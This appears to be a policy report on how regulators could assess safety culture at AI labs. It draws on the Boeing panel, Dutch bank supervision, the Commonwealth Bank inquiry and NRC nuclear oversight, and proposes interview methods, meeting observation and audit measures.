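Panel members had to sign nondisclosure agreements with the FAA and Boeing. The agreements kept them from having assistants help with the documents and from publishing anything proprietary. Boeing had stamped "proprietary" on every page it supplied, so readers of the final report can't check the evidence behind many of its findings.

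All of the panel's requests went through two Boeing contacts, and Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews. The company therefore knew what the panel was looking for and could easily have known who was talking to the panel. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees. Some panel members felt that employees treated the conversation as an audit, because the employees asked almost no questions.

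In describing its method, the panel does not explain how it chose the interviewees, and the interview team did not write its criteria for judging the answers until the interviews were over. The findings mostly refer to "many" or "some" employees without giving numbers, and "some" out of 250 could mean four people or 60. The panel was also not fully independent of the FAA, because the law reserved a seat for an FAA employee who oversees aircraft makers. The manager of the FAA's Boeing certification office filled that seat.

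These weaknesses make it hard to say how common each problem was, but they do not undermine the main findings. Any bias from the briefings and company contacts would probably have favored Boeing, yet employees still described retaliation. The interviews also matched the unions' own surveys on whether staff understood the company's safety programs.

### Whom to interview at a lab

Sixty interviews should be enough for a first assessment of a lab with about 3,000 staff. At the panel's pace of roughly 23 a week, they would take less than three weeks. The assessor could divide them like this:

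| Group | Interviews | How to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and monitoring staff, including night shifts | 15 | Staff list and on-call schedule |
| People who run or approve releases | 8 | Approval files |
| People who objected to a decision and lost | 8 | Messages from the weeks before past releases |
| People who left in the past year | 8 | Payroll records |
| Contractors | 6 | Invoices and building passes |
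| Staff from any other team | 10 | Random selection |
| Executives and board members | 5 | Organization chart |

People who lost an argument can describe how the lab handles dissent, but they may have been wrong. The assessor should ask whether anyone answered their objection with reasons, then separately interview the person who overruled them. If both sides agree on what happened and disagree only about the risk, the lab may have handled the matter well.

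The ten people chosen at random can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Including them also protects the other interviewees, because a manager can't assume that everyone on the schedule has complained about something.

### Asking about events

Most people will say yes if an official asks whether their company takes safety seriously. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 handbook by the Dutch central bank, recommends asking interviewees for a story about something that happened and then exploring it. This resembles the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954. One reason for this approach is that what people believe they do is often very different from what they actually do. The Dutch supervisors also pick one major decision, such as a merger or a new product, ask everyone about it, and compare the accounts.

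| Question that invites an opinion | Question about an event |
|---|---|
| Does the company put safety first? | When did somebody last delay a release over a safety concern? What happened to that person afterward? |
| Do you feel able to speak up? | What was the last problem you noticed? Whom did you tell, and what did they do? |
| Is there too much schedule pressure? | Which test did your team last shorten or skip? Who decided? |
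| Are executives open to criticism? | When did you last see an executive change a decision? What changed it? |

After each story, the interviewer should ask when it happened, who else was there and where there might be a record of it. The notes should separate what the person saw from what they heard from others or concluded for themselves. If the assessors have already built a timeline, they should show it only after the person has told the story, because people tend to fit their memories to a document in front of them. They should also ask for an example of a warning that the lab handled well, or they will hear only about failures.

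Two assessors should attend each interview, one to ask the questions and one to write down the answers as close to word for word as possible, because exact words can matter. At one financial institution, Dutch supervisors noticed that board members kept using the word "respect" and asked each of them what it meant. The supervisors concluded that the board was still at a polite early stage and that its members were holding back criticism. If a lab's staff keep repeating a phrase, the cause may be a shared habit or a lawyer's briefing. Asking each person for an example can help tell which.

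### Protecting the people who talk

Access agreements and laws can protect interviewees from retaliation, but interviewees are safer if managers never find out who said what. Assessors should send the invitations themselves instead of going through a company contact, and hold the interviews outside the office or by video on personal devices. They should also explain at the start what they cannot keep secret, such as evidence of an immediate danger to the public.

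A quotation can identify the speaker even without a name. The published report on Australia's Commonwealth Bank quotes "one Group Executive" several times, and the investigators had held culture interviews with only 11 members of the bank's executive committee. Colleagues may well have recognized each other's opinions. With a group that small, it is safer to paraphrase, or to publish only what at least two people said.

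Details that few employees know can identify the person who reported them. If only one engineer knew that a test had failed, asking her manager about the failure would expose her as the source. The assessor can instead request all the test results for that month, find the failure there, and ask the manager about the record.

Retaliation can also come months after the assessors have left. Assessors should contact interviewees again six months and a year after the interviews to ask about changes in pay, duties and supervisors. They can compare the answers with what happened to colleagues in similar jobs who were not interviewed. A bad performance review after an interview may be deserved, but the lab would need to explain a pattern of them.

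### Coding the answers and knowing when to stop

Sixty interviews could produce a thousand pages of notes, and assessors can easily remember the most dramatic story and forget the dull ones. To avoid this, they can code the notes, which means marking whether each interview describes particular kinds of event. One code might be "a concern reached somebody who could act on it, and that person replied". The team should define the codes before the interviews begin. It can add more later, but must then apply them to every earlier interview.

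Two readers should code the notes separately, without seeing names or each other's marks. Suppose both mark this code as present in 30 of the 60 interviews and absent in 18, and they disagree about the other 12. They agree 80 percent of the time, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each reader marks 36 interviews (60 percent) as present, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

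κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With a kappa of 0.58, the definition is probably too vague. Perhaps one reader counted "thanks, noted" as a reply and the other did not. The readers should decide whether such responses count, rewrite the definition and code all 60 interviews again. Even a high kappa does not prove the readers right, because two readers with the same background can make the same mistake.

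The final report should give counts, such as "nine of 15 safety staff described a concern that nobody answered", unless the group is so small that a count would identify people. The counts are not estimates for the whole lab, because the assessors choose most interviewees for what they are likely to know.

A few interviews in a row that reveal nothing new are weak evidence that there is nothing left to learn, although researchers often stop at that point. If a fifth of a large group could describe a problem that the assessors have not heard about, there is a 33 percent chance (0.8^5) that five randomly chosen members would all fail to mention it, and an 11 percent chance that ten would. A sensible rule is to complete the planned interviews, then continue in each large group until ten interviews in a row have revealed no new kind of event. In a team of eight, the assessors should talk to everyone.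 They should also reserve about 15 extra interviews for people whose names come up, and should not stop while a serious allegation remains unchecked.

### How the Dutch central bank studies boards

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank concluded that financial figures and governance rules were not enough to show whether a bank was sound. In 2010 it began to supervise behavior and culture directly. It added organizational psychologists and change-management experts to its staff, according to VoxEU's *Supervising culture and behaviour*. By 2015 it had done 52 examinations and found serious cultural problems in more than half the boards it assessed. That share is probably higher than in the industry as a whole, since supervisors choose institutions partly because of existing concerns.

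Examiners first review the institution's documents and meet its managers to explain the purpose of the examination. Board members then assess themselves in writing, though De Nederlandsche Bank says some find this difficult and send a curriculum vitae instead. The examiners then conduct interviews and sometimes survey staff.

Two supervisors usually attend a board meeting late in the process. They concentrate on how people discuss a subject rather than on the subject. They note who speaks, how often and for how long, whom the chair calls on, and whose comments change the discussion. They also watch faces and posture. At some meetings one or two people dominate while the others hardly speak, or the board approves decisions with little discussion.

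Afterward, each supervisor organizes the findings alone before the team discusses them. The team accepts a conclusion only if several methods point to it. It then presents its findings to colleagues who took no part in the examination, including some from the country's other financial supervisor, and these colleagues look for flaws. This review is a good way to correct a bias that two readers share.

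De Nederlandsche Bank's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) describes what supervisors saw at 19 banks from 2015 onward. On boards that encouraged criticism, the chair asked people to speak up and nobody reacted defensively to objections. About half the banks did not sufficiently involve the staff responsible for checking risks. Critical discussion was particularly limited at banks with an optimistic view of their own risk culture, so a lab's confidence in its culture should not reassure an observer.

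The Dutch approach concentrates on the top of an organization and spends less time on how culture develops among ordinary staff, according to *De Nederlandsche Bank*, a profile by the UK's Financial Reporting Council. The panel on Boeing interviewed line workers but does not describe attending the company's decision meetings. An agency assessing a lab should both interview ordinary staff and observe decision meetings, which need not be a huge project. When Ireland's central bank reviewed five retail banks with Dutch help, it held 75 interviews, collected more than 500 survey responses, spent 1,400 hours reading and observed meetings at the banks, according to its report *Building a consumer focused culture*. That is about 15 interviews and 280 hours of reading per bank.

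### Australia's inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

In 2017, Australia's financial intelligence agency took Commonwealth Bank to court over breaches of anti-money-laundering rules. The case was the latest in a series of scandals at the country's largest financial institution. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, appointed three people to find out how the bank's organization and culture had contributed to the scandals.

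*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) drew on more than 90 interviews with current and former directors and staff, about 6,000 survey responses and over 10,000 documents. The inquiry team also held 11 confidential focus groups with about 110 randomly chosen managers. Focus groups can quickly show how a procedure works in practice, but they are poorly suited to raising accusations against colleagues.

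The inquiry team studied the executive committee's agendas, papers and minutes, analyzed data on its meetings, and interviewed its members about how they argued and made decisions. The inquiry's detailed list of activities does not include sitting in on meetings. The committee's charter required open challenge, but the papers from 2017 showed no real focus on it. One executive said that some decisions were "driven by the best debater". Several interviewees said people put relationships first, so they took strong criticism as a failure to collaborate.

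An internal review at the bank noted problems with its credit card insurance in 2013, and auditors found in 2015 that staff were mis-selling it. The bank did not announce that it would withdraw the product until March 2018. Executives disagreed about the product, and the committee had no mandate to decide, so it left the disagreement unresolved. A lab could get stuck in the same way if its safety and product chiefs disagree about a model and nobody has clear authority to halt it.

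In focus groups, staff at the bank said it was safe to speak up about problems, but that it could take a long time for anyone to act.

Laker and colleagues published their findings in full, whereas the Dutch central bank keeps its findings on individual institutions confidential. Publication lets outsiders judge the evidence, though it may make executives more guarded. APRA's terms of reference for the inquiry did not cover its own supervision of the bank, even though APRA staff did much of the fieldwork and one of the three panel members had chaired APRA until 2014.

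### What to record at a release meeting

At a lab, the most useful meeting to observe is the one where people decide whether to release a model. The observers should read the test results beforehand and then record:

- who attended, who was missing, and who had the authority to say no
- when participants received the test results, and whether any tests were unfinished
- how many minutes the group spent on each subject
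- every objection or warning, in the speaker's words, and the reply
- whether the chair asked for disagreement, and whether the most senior person gave an opinion first
- what the group decided, who made the decision, and who must deal with any open problem by what date

Observers' notes should describe events and leave interpretation for later. Suppose an engineer mentions that a test for misuse is only half finished. A vice president asks whether it has found anything, hears that it has not, and moves on to pricing. An observer who writes "leaders dismiss safety concerns" has recorded a conclusion that the vice president can dispute. It is more useful to record what each person said and that the exchange took 40 seconds of a one-hour meeting.

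One observer can track the time while the other writes down what people say. Afterward they should talk privately to the people who spoke least and compare their notes with the official minutes. If the minutes omit something an engineer said, minutes of earlier meetings may have similar gaps.

Decisions may be made outside the formal meetings that observers attend. Dutch supervisors found boards whose informal decisions had made the formal process "obsolete". If a lab has already promised customers a launch date, the people at its release meeting may have little left to decide. Observers should therefore ask for access to the chat threads and smaller meetings that precede it.

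Observers should stay silent, since their role is to watch the decision and not to share responsibility for it. The one exception is when they believe a release would put people in immediate danger. The agency and the lab should agree in advance on whom the observers would tell and how quickly that person must respond.

### People who know they are being watched

A common objection is that people behave better in front of a regulator. The Dutch central bank replies that its observations go fairly naturally. It quotes Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, who had doubted the arrangement would work but found that "within a few minutes it was a totally normal meeting". This is weak evidence, because Wynaendts was speaking publicly about his own supervisor, and a chief executive may not notice that a junior colleague has kept quiet.

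Being watched probably changes how people behave in meetings, and not always for the better. A chair who rarely invites objections may do so, but an engineer who usually objects may stay silent to avoid embarrassing the company in front of officials. As with survey results, the agency should give more weight to bad signs than to good ones, because an executive who mocks a warning in front of a regulator is unlikely to respond better in private.

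The agency can also check how much its presence changes meetings. Many companies record or automatically transcribe their video meetings, so assessors could compare the meetings they observe with a few chosen at random from before the lab knew about the assessment. If the last ten release meetings took about 20 minutes each and nobody objected, but the observed one lasts an hour and includes four objections, the assessors' presence has probably changed it. Attending several meetings over a few months would also help, because it is hard for staff to keep up a performance when a deadline is close.

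### The role of judgment

Another objection is that two observers can watch the same meeting and disagree about whether it was healthy. Bank supervisors accept that judgment plays a part. Elderson (2024), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, told banks in a speech that it was natural for there to be "some question marks" about how supervisors use judgment when assessing risk culture. The Dutch handbook says that the inspections it describes are not scientific and that a supervisor's profession, age and upbringing can affect what they see.

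Separate notes and challenge from colleagues reduce this problem, but Dutch practice has another weakness. The supervisors usually do the interviews before they observe a meeting, and they report that the observation "solidifies" the picture they already had. That picture may have been right, or they may have seen what they expected to see. Their own handbook lists this second possibility, confirmation bias, among the errors to look for in boards. A lab's assessors could guard against it by including one observer who has not read the interview notes.

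The handbook also cites an independent evaluation in which board members of nine institutions, outside experts and others responded well to the Dutch method. Their approval suggests the method is professional and tolerable, but not that its conclusions are accurate. To test accuracy, supervisors would have to compare their findings with what later happened at the institutions, including those they had rated well.

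Until such evidence exists, assessors can rely less on judgment by starting with facts about who holds power. Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at the Dutch central bank, told Starling Insights that he was careful not to focus too much on culture. He gave the example of a dominant shareholder who is also the chief executive, an arrangement that can make staff less likely to speak up. An assessor can use documents to establish whether a lab has such a person, then use interviews and observation to find out whether people contradict them.

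## How nuclear inspectors judge safety culture

Unlike Dutch supervisors, who study a bank's culture directly by watching its board at work, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly infer a nuclear plant's culture from what goes wrong with its equipment and procedures. The NRC adopted this system, the Reactor Oversight Process, in 2000, after critics complained that its earlier ratings were inconsistent and highly subjective, according to King's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). An AI regulator could learn from the system's record, which includes a notorious failure, and from the deep cuts the NRC made in 2026.

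### From one finding to a pattern

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They observe operators and maintenance crews and read the plant's own log of problems. Specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and security. The company also reports quarterly data, for example on unplanned reactor shutdowns.

When inspectors notice a problem, they first decide whether the company failed to meet a legal requirement or its own standards, and whether it could have prevented the failure. If both are true and the problem is more than minor, they record a finding. The NRC then grades the finding by risk as Green (very low), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). For reactor equipment, the grade depends largely on how much the problem raised the calculated chance of core damage. McKenna's *Results of the Safety Culture Program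 Effectiveness Review* (2023), an internal NRC review, reports that about 99 percent of all results are Green, so one can learn little about most plants from the colors alone.

To learn more from Green findings, inspectors tag about 80 percent of them with their main human or organizational cause. The tags fall into three areas: human performance, the way a plant identifies and resolves problems, and whether staff feel free to raise concerns. For example, a stuck valve, an overheated pump and a blocked fire door may be technically unrelated. But if inspectors tag all three as cases of crews ignoring written procedures, they have evidence of a problem in how the plant is run.

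Every six months the NRC counts the past year's findings by tag. Its manual for these reviews, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), defines a "theme" as 20 findings tagged for human performance or 12 tagged for problem resolution. The NRC reports any theme to the company in a letter. If the same theme appears in three letters in a row, the NRC opens a formal "cross-cutting issue" and follows it up. If the issue persists, the NRC may ask the company to have its safety culture assessed, and senior NRC officials may eventually meet the company's board.

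Meanwhile, the colors determine how closely the NRC inspects the plant.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Added inspection | Attention to safety culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the company discovered itself | None | Cause tags |
| 2 | Other White results | Procedure 95001 | Inspectors check that the company considered culture as a cause |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Procedure 95002 | Inspectors judge the company's analysis for themselves, and the NRC may request an independent assessment |
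| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Procedure 95003 | Outsiders assess the culture, and the NRC makes its own assessment or validates theirs |
| 5 | The NRC has lost confidence that the company can run the plant safely | Shutdown order and special oversight | As in Column 4 |

In Column 3, the company's own staff can do the "independent" assessment, as long as they have no responsibility for the area being assessed. In Column 4, the assessors must come from outside the company. NRC officials need approval from the agency's top staff official to do more or less than the table prescribes, and the NRC publishes the reasons for any exception.

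### Davis-Besse

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In one place, only a thin stainless steel lining was left to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over years, and the plant had good NRC ratings at the time.

Investigators identified weaknesses in safety culture as the root cause. That September, the NRC's own task force reported that a lack of a questioning attitude had contributed. Inspectors were already supposed to check whether staff could raise concerns, but those checks had not revealed the plant's problems.

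When the NRC's commissioners considered how to respond in 2004, they rejected regular inspections of safety culture and told staff not to survey plant employees. Inspectors were to rely on their own observations and on objective findings. From 2006, the cause tags covered more of the habits that make up a safety culture, and teams investigating events had to consider culture too. The NRC also set rules for assessing culture at plants in Columns 3 and 4.

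Because this approach ties criticism to specific events, the criticism is easier to defend when a company disputes it. But the approach works poorly for a plant with a bad culture and few visible failures, as Davis-Besse had appeared to be. McKenna's team later suggested, as one option, assessing culture every two or three years. Each assessment would take 60 to 80 hours of inspection, a small addition to a program that then took about 2,000 hours per plant each year.

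### Grand Gulf and Pilgrim

The steps can work slowly, as they did at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, where NRC inspectors documented concerns about safety culture as early as 2016. The plant received an unusually large number of human performance tags, enough for a theme but not for a formal issue. It also had three White results within four years, all in the category for events that can upset a reactor's normal operation.

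Until 2015, a plant with two White results in one category moved to Column 3, where inspectors could examine its safety culture themselves. The NRC then raised the threshold to three. McKenna's team found that two plants, including Grand Gulf, stayed in Column 2 but would have reached Column 3 under the old rule.

Grand Gulf reached Column 3 in 2020 with a Yellow result. The company had outsiders assess its culture before the 95002 inspectors arrived. In November 2021, the inspectors reported causes that the company's analysis had missed, including a failure to learn from events at other plants. Grand Gulf had not returned to Column 3 by March 2023, but about five years had passed between the first documented concerns and the inspectors' report.

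McKenna's team thought an earlier assessment might have prevented some of the plant's problems. Other NRC staff and managers defended the higher threshold, saying it reflected the actual risk. The experience of one plant can't show which side is right.

Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, fell further down the scale. It entered Column 3 under the old rule, failed to fix its problems within a year, and dropped to Column 4 in 2015. The 95003 team found several cultural weaknesses that the company had not dealt with. In May 2017 the team concluded that the company's plans could work if managers carried them out properly. Inspectors had earlier noticed two themes in Pilgrim's tags, but the regional office had decided not to open a formal issue for either, in line with the rules.

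Only five plants had a culture assessment under procedure 95003 between 2006 and 2023, and none of them later returned to Column 3 or 4. That is encouraging, although two of the five, Pilgrim and Fort Calhoun, closed within a few years. The procedure also requires the team to judge whether the NRC responded properly as the plant declined. An AI agency should copy this requirement, since reviews of Starliner and Boeing's airliners found serious faults on the government's side.

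### Whether the tags give early warning

McKenna's team compared tags with later ratings from 2007 to 2021. Among plants in Column 1, 42 percent of those with at least 14 human performance tags in a year moved to a worse column the next year, compared with 18 percent of the others. For problem resolution, the figures were 43 percent for plants with at least six tags and 17 percent for the rest.

These differences are large, but the tags may explain only part of them. Inspectors tag most findings, so a plant with many tags usually has many findings, and a count of findings might have worked about as well. Inspectors who distrust a plant may also search harder, which would raise both the number of tags and the chance of a worse rating. And more than half of the plants with many tags stayed in Column 1.

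The evidence still suggests the NRC waits too long to act. Its formal thresholds are 20 and 12 tags, but the risk of decline was already more than twice as high at 14 and 6.

Formal warnings have also often failed to change what companies do. A 2014 review found no relationship between these warnings and later ratings. Two plants with open issues entered Column 3 in 2008, and inspectors accepted the companies' own analyses of their culture instead of doing an independent analysis. Both plants were back in Column 3 in 2010. By 2011 one was in Column 4 and the other was under the special process for troubled plants that have shut down.

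In 2015 the NRC raised the threshold for a formal issue. It based the new threshold on findings from 2009 to 2013, but Green findings then fell by almost 75 percent between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the NRC changed how inspectors screened problems. By the time of McKenna's review, no plant had met the new threshold for human performance or problem resolution. An official who saw only the absence of formal issues might have concluded that the industry's safety culture had improved.

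McKenna's team judged the whole approach highly effective in Column 4 but only partly effective in Columns 1 and 2. The team's leader managed the NRC's safety culture program, so she had reason to defend it and to seek its expansion. The team's admission of weakness is therefore more credible than its recommendation to expand the program.

### Letters about fear

The NRC uses the term "safety conscious work environment" for a workplace where employees feel free to raise safety concerns and managers promptly review them, resolve them and report back. Such an environment is the only part of safety culture with a direct legal basis, because federal rules forbid companies from punishing staff who raise these concerns.

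Inspectors rarely detect workers' fear of speaking up through equipment failures, and by 2023 they had used the tag for it only three times. The NRC relies more on workers who contact it directly, and it can send trained assessors to interview their colleagues. If it concludes that people are afraid to speak up, it may send the company a public "chilling effect letter" asking for a response and a plan.

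The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, received one on March 23, 2016, about its Watts Bar plant. The NRC (2016) said that some operations employees may not have felt free to raise concerns, and that people outside the control room may have improperly directed licensed operators. TVA was then preparing to start a second reactor. It later acknowledged that some workers may have felt intimidated or sensed an emphasis on production over safety, according to Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment*.

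That summer, NRC inspectors met 136 workers in 17 focus groups and found that the problems extended beyond the operations department. In April 2017, TVA's inspector general reported that the plant had still not restored a proper safety culture (Lochbaum 2017, *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*). After mediation in June, the NRC issued an order that committed TVA to a long list of corrective actions. TVA was still briefing the agency on its progress in October 2018 (Southeast Compact Commission, *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*).

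So the letter exposed the problem but did not fix it quickly. Early action can work better. At another plant, the NRC asked the company to investigate fear in its radiation protection department, and the company confirmed the problem and corrected it before the department's performance declined.

The method depends on workers being willing to contact the regulator. If they are too frightened or too loyal to do so, the regulator may never send the company a letter.

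### What the NRC cut in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient and to review the cause-tag program, among other subjects. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens". That July, the NRC began doing the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of an average number. Its commissioners approved larger changes in two decisions, recorded in Safford's *Staff Requirements* (January 2026) and Herrera's *Staff Requirements* (March 2026).

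| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection per plant | About 2,018 hours a year | About 1,245 hours in the staff's plan |
| Bar for recording a finding | More than minor, which could include a problem that might have led to something worse | Some actual impact, such as a shutdown or a safety system that could not work |
| Cause tags | A specific cause | Only the broad area |
| White results | Three in one category led to Column 3 | They never add up to Column 3 |
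| Team inspection of how the plant handles problems | Every two years, four people, four subjects | Every three years, two people, one subject |

The staff wanted to abolish that team inspection, but the commissioners kept a smaller version. They also made engineering inspections less frequent than the staff proposed. By the NRC's figures, these two changes would bring the total down to about 1,160 hours. The team will now look only at how the company corrects problems. Reviewing whether people can speak freely has become an optional task for other inspections, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*.

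Supporters point out that the industry has become much safer. King reports that events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60 percent over 25 years, and that unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the system's first five years. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent since 2000. King also notes that inspectors applied the old threshold for findings inconsistently, and that the team inspection of how plants handle problems had produced no White findings in ten years.

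Commissioner Bradley Crowell approved most of the package but objected to parts of this reasoning in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. He argued that the team inspection was meant to check whether the plant could find and fix its own problems before they became serious, so a lack of White findings did not prove the inspection useless. He also pointed out that inspection hours had peaked at nearly 2,400 around 2007 to 2012, so the NRC had already cut more than King's comparison suggested. With a higher threshold for findings, some problems that used to appear in public reports will now appear only in the company's own records. The staff listed a possible delay in noticing early signs of decline among the drawbacks.

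Cutting hours on subjects where inspectors rarely find anything is reasonable. But the industry's record improved while the NRC was inspecting more, so the record can't show that safety will hold up with less. Davis-Besse also had good ratings. (The staff's plan reduces the hours for checking acid corrosion, the kind of damage found there, which may be sensible after two decades of attention to it.)

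The case for the changes to culture oversight is weaker. McKenna's team had recommended letting inspectors assess culture in Column 2. The NRC added guidance in 2024 on culture concerns in quarterly reviews, but under the 2026 rules a plant can collect White results indefinitely without reaching Column 3. A plant with Grand Gulf's three White results would still need a Yellow one to get there. Under the January decision, staff were to reconsider the tag thresholds, but the manual issued in May still used 20 and 12. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes the new screening rules as already in the inspection manuals. Inspectors will probably record fewer findings, so themes will become even rarer. The NRC plans to finish its review of the effects in December 2028.

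### What carries over to AI labs

Nuclear inspectors have advantages that an AI regulator would lack. A reactor's design changes little from year to year, while an AI lab may change its models, software and teams within a month. A reactor's license also sets out in detail how the company must run it, and the NRC can compare one plant with dozens of others and draw on decades of failure data.

Inspectors can record a finding only if a company has breached a standard. If OpenAI had no written rule in June 2026 on when to stop a test, an inspector could have criticized its on-call staff's advice to keep the test running, but could not have recorded a violation. The NRC's practice of holding companies to their own standards would partly solve this, because labs have published safety frameworks and California requires large developers to follow theirs. But if those were the only standards, a lab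 with vague promises would get fewer findings than one with precise promises. A regulator would therefore also need a few common rules, such as who must approve a restart after an incident.

Nuclear risk grades are harder to copy because nobody can calculate how much an unread alert raises the chance of a catastrophe, as engineers can for a broken pump. An AI agency could instead grade an incident by how many safeguards still worked and whether it affected anyone outside the lab. These grades would be rough judgments, so the agency should publish its reasons and not impose a penalty based on the grade alone.

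Fixed thresholds for tags would not work either. The NRC based its thresholds on five years of data from a whole industry, but they became nearly impossible to reach when inspectors started recording less. With half a dozen labs, nobody knows how many findings are normal.

The tags would also work well for AI developers, because an inspector can ask why something happened without a risk model. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An inspector who tagged each one "warning did not reach the people in charge" might have noticed the pattern in time. That tag is easier to choose in hindsight, since an inspector who saw only the first sign might have blamed a software setting. Still, it would be far more useful than a broad label such as "human performance", so an AI agency should not copy the NRC's switch to broad areas.

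An AI agency could also adopt the NRC's system of rising scrutiny if it shortened the steps. The NRC opens a formal issue a year after it first reports a theme, when some of the findings behind that theme may be almost two years old. A lab could have replaced its main model several times by then. An AI agency should review tags at least monthly and do its own examination of the lab's culture after a second serious incident, without waiting for a worse one. The study of 63 nuclear sites that compared survey scores with NRC findings suggests also surveying staff, a cheap addition that the NRC's commissioners rejected.

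Resident inspectors would be valuable at a lab because so much changes between visits. One bill before Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An agency with a few dozen staff could probably handle the inspections. At the NRC's old rate of about 2,000 hours per plant a year, routine inspection of six labs would take 12,000 hours, or about seven people inspecting for 1,800 hours each. Preparation, reports and supervision would add to that, and inspections would take longer at first because inspectors would have no established procedures to follow.

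### Inspectors who identify with their site

A resident inspector may spend years at one plant. The people she inspects explain the equipment to her, and some become her neighbors. She sees how hard they work and may hesitate to embarrass them over a small lapse. She also gets used to the plant and may overlook a stain that would alarm a visitor. Normalization of deviance can therefore affect inspectors as well as operators, so having resident inspectors, as Davis-Besse did, is not a complete safeguard.

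The NRC has long limited a resident inspector's stay at one plant, traditionally to seven years, and it also sends in teams from elsewhere. Crowell argued for keeping the team inspection of how plants handle problems, partly because inspectors who are not assigned to a site can judge it more objectively. The 2026 changes rely more on the residents, who take over some of the regional specialists' work, and make the visiting team smaller.

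The risk would be greater at an AI lab. An inspector with the right skills may have friends there, as some of METR's staff do, or may hope to work there later for much higher pay. Because there are so few labs, the agency would also have few places to send her next. Seven years at one lab would be far too long. If the agency moved residents every year or so, it would lose some of their knowledge of the company, but much of that knowledge would soon be out of date anyway.

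Visitors should also check the resident's judgment. Once or twice a year, inspectors who have never worked at the lab could review a random sample of the problems the resident dismissed as minor. If they would have recorded many of these problems as findings, the agency should reopen those cases and consider moving the resident.

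## What to measure inside an AI lab

Every US nuclear plant reports the same basic figures, such as its number of unplanned shutdowns, so inspectors can compare plants. AI labs have no equivalent. The closest is a list in the EU's Code of Practice, but much of it relies on what labs say about themselves. An auditor who wants more has to build measures from records that labs already keep and account for AI agents, which now do much of the labs' work.

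### The EU Code's seven indicators

Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter gives seven example indicators of such a culture, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the text by one of the people who led the drafting.

| Indicator | What an auditor can check | What the lab can only attest |
|---|---|---|
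| Leaders set the tone "from the top", for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | When they explained it, and to whom | That they act on it when nobody is looking |
| The lab allows "challenge of decisions" about risk | Objections and replies in decision records | That nobody held back an objection |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus plans and reporting lines | That managers apply no informal pressure |
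| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns | The results, if an outsider ran the survey | The results, if the lab ran it |
| Reporting channels are "actively used" and the lab acts on reports "appropriately" | The dates of reports and replies | That each response was adequate |
| The lab tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Both | Very little |
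| The lab does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Changes in the pay and duties of known whistleblowers | That there was no subtle or unrecorded retaliation |

The Code joins these examples with "and/or", so a lab need not meet all of them. The example on retaliation covers only people who give information to the authorities. A lab could punish an engineer for complaining to her manager without contradicting that example, although EU whistleblowing law might protect her.

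The whistleblower policy is the easiest item to check and probably the least informative. AIWI considers even a strong policy insufficient evidence on its own, but publishing the policy lets outsiders look for gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies, and four received a zero on whether they have a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own, although Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels and includes a no-retaliation clause.

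An earlier draft of the Code proposed more indicators that auditors could count. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) suggested that labs document the AI-related whistleblower reports they received, by type of concern, and how long they took to respond and to act. It also suggested checking whether labs fixed the problems they found in reviews of their own frameworks before releasing a model or starting the next review. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such indicators and said not to expect them in the final version.

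Both drafts warned against "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". That worry is reasonable, but auditors can still ask for the figures. The final Code requires signatories to track their key decisions about risk and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request, so many of the necessary records should exist.

### Eight measures from ordinary records

Twelve measures would give an auditor a reasonable start. They are a new set, based on what went wrong at NASA, Boeing, nuclear plants and AI labs, and nobody has tested whether they predict accidents. Eight of them would suit almost any company that makes hazardous products.

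| Measure | Definition | Record | What a bad value suggests | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Days the safety team had to test a release, divided by the days in the first approved plan | Project plan with its edit history, test logs | Deadlines override tests | Plan fewer days from the start |
| Releases held back | Share of planned releases, including internal ones, that somebody delayed or stopped on safety grounds | Release calendar, approval files | If it stays at zero, nobody can stop a launch or nobody dares | Relabel ordinary delays as safety delays |
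| Exceptions | Times the lab departed from its own safety framework, and who approved each | Exception log, checked against approval files | The rules give way when they are inconvenient | Loosen the rule so that no exception is needed |
| Age of corrective actions | Days since the lab opened each unfinished action | Ticket system | The lab finds problems but does not fix them | Close an old ticket and open a new one |
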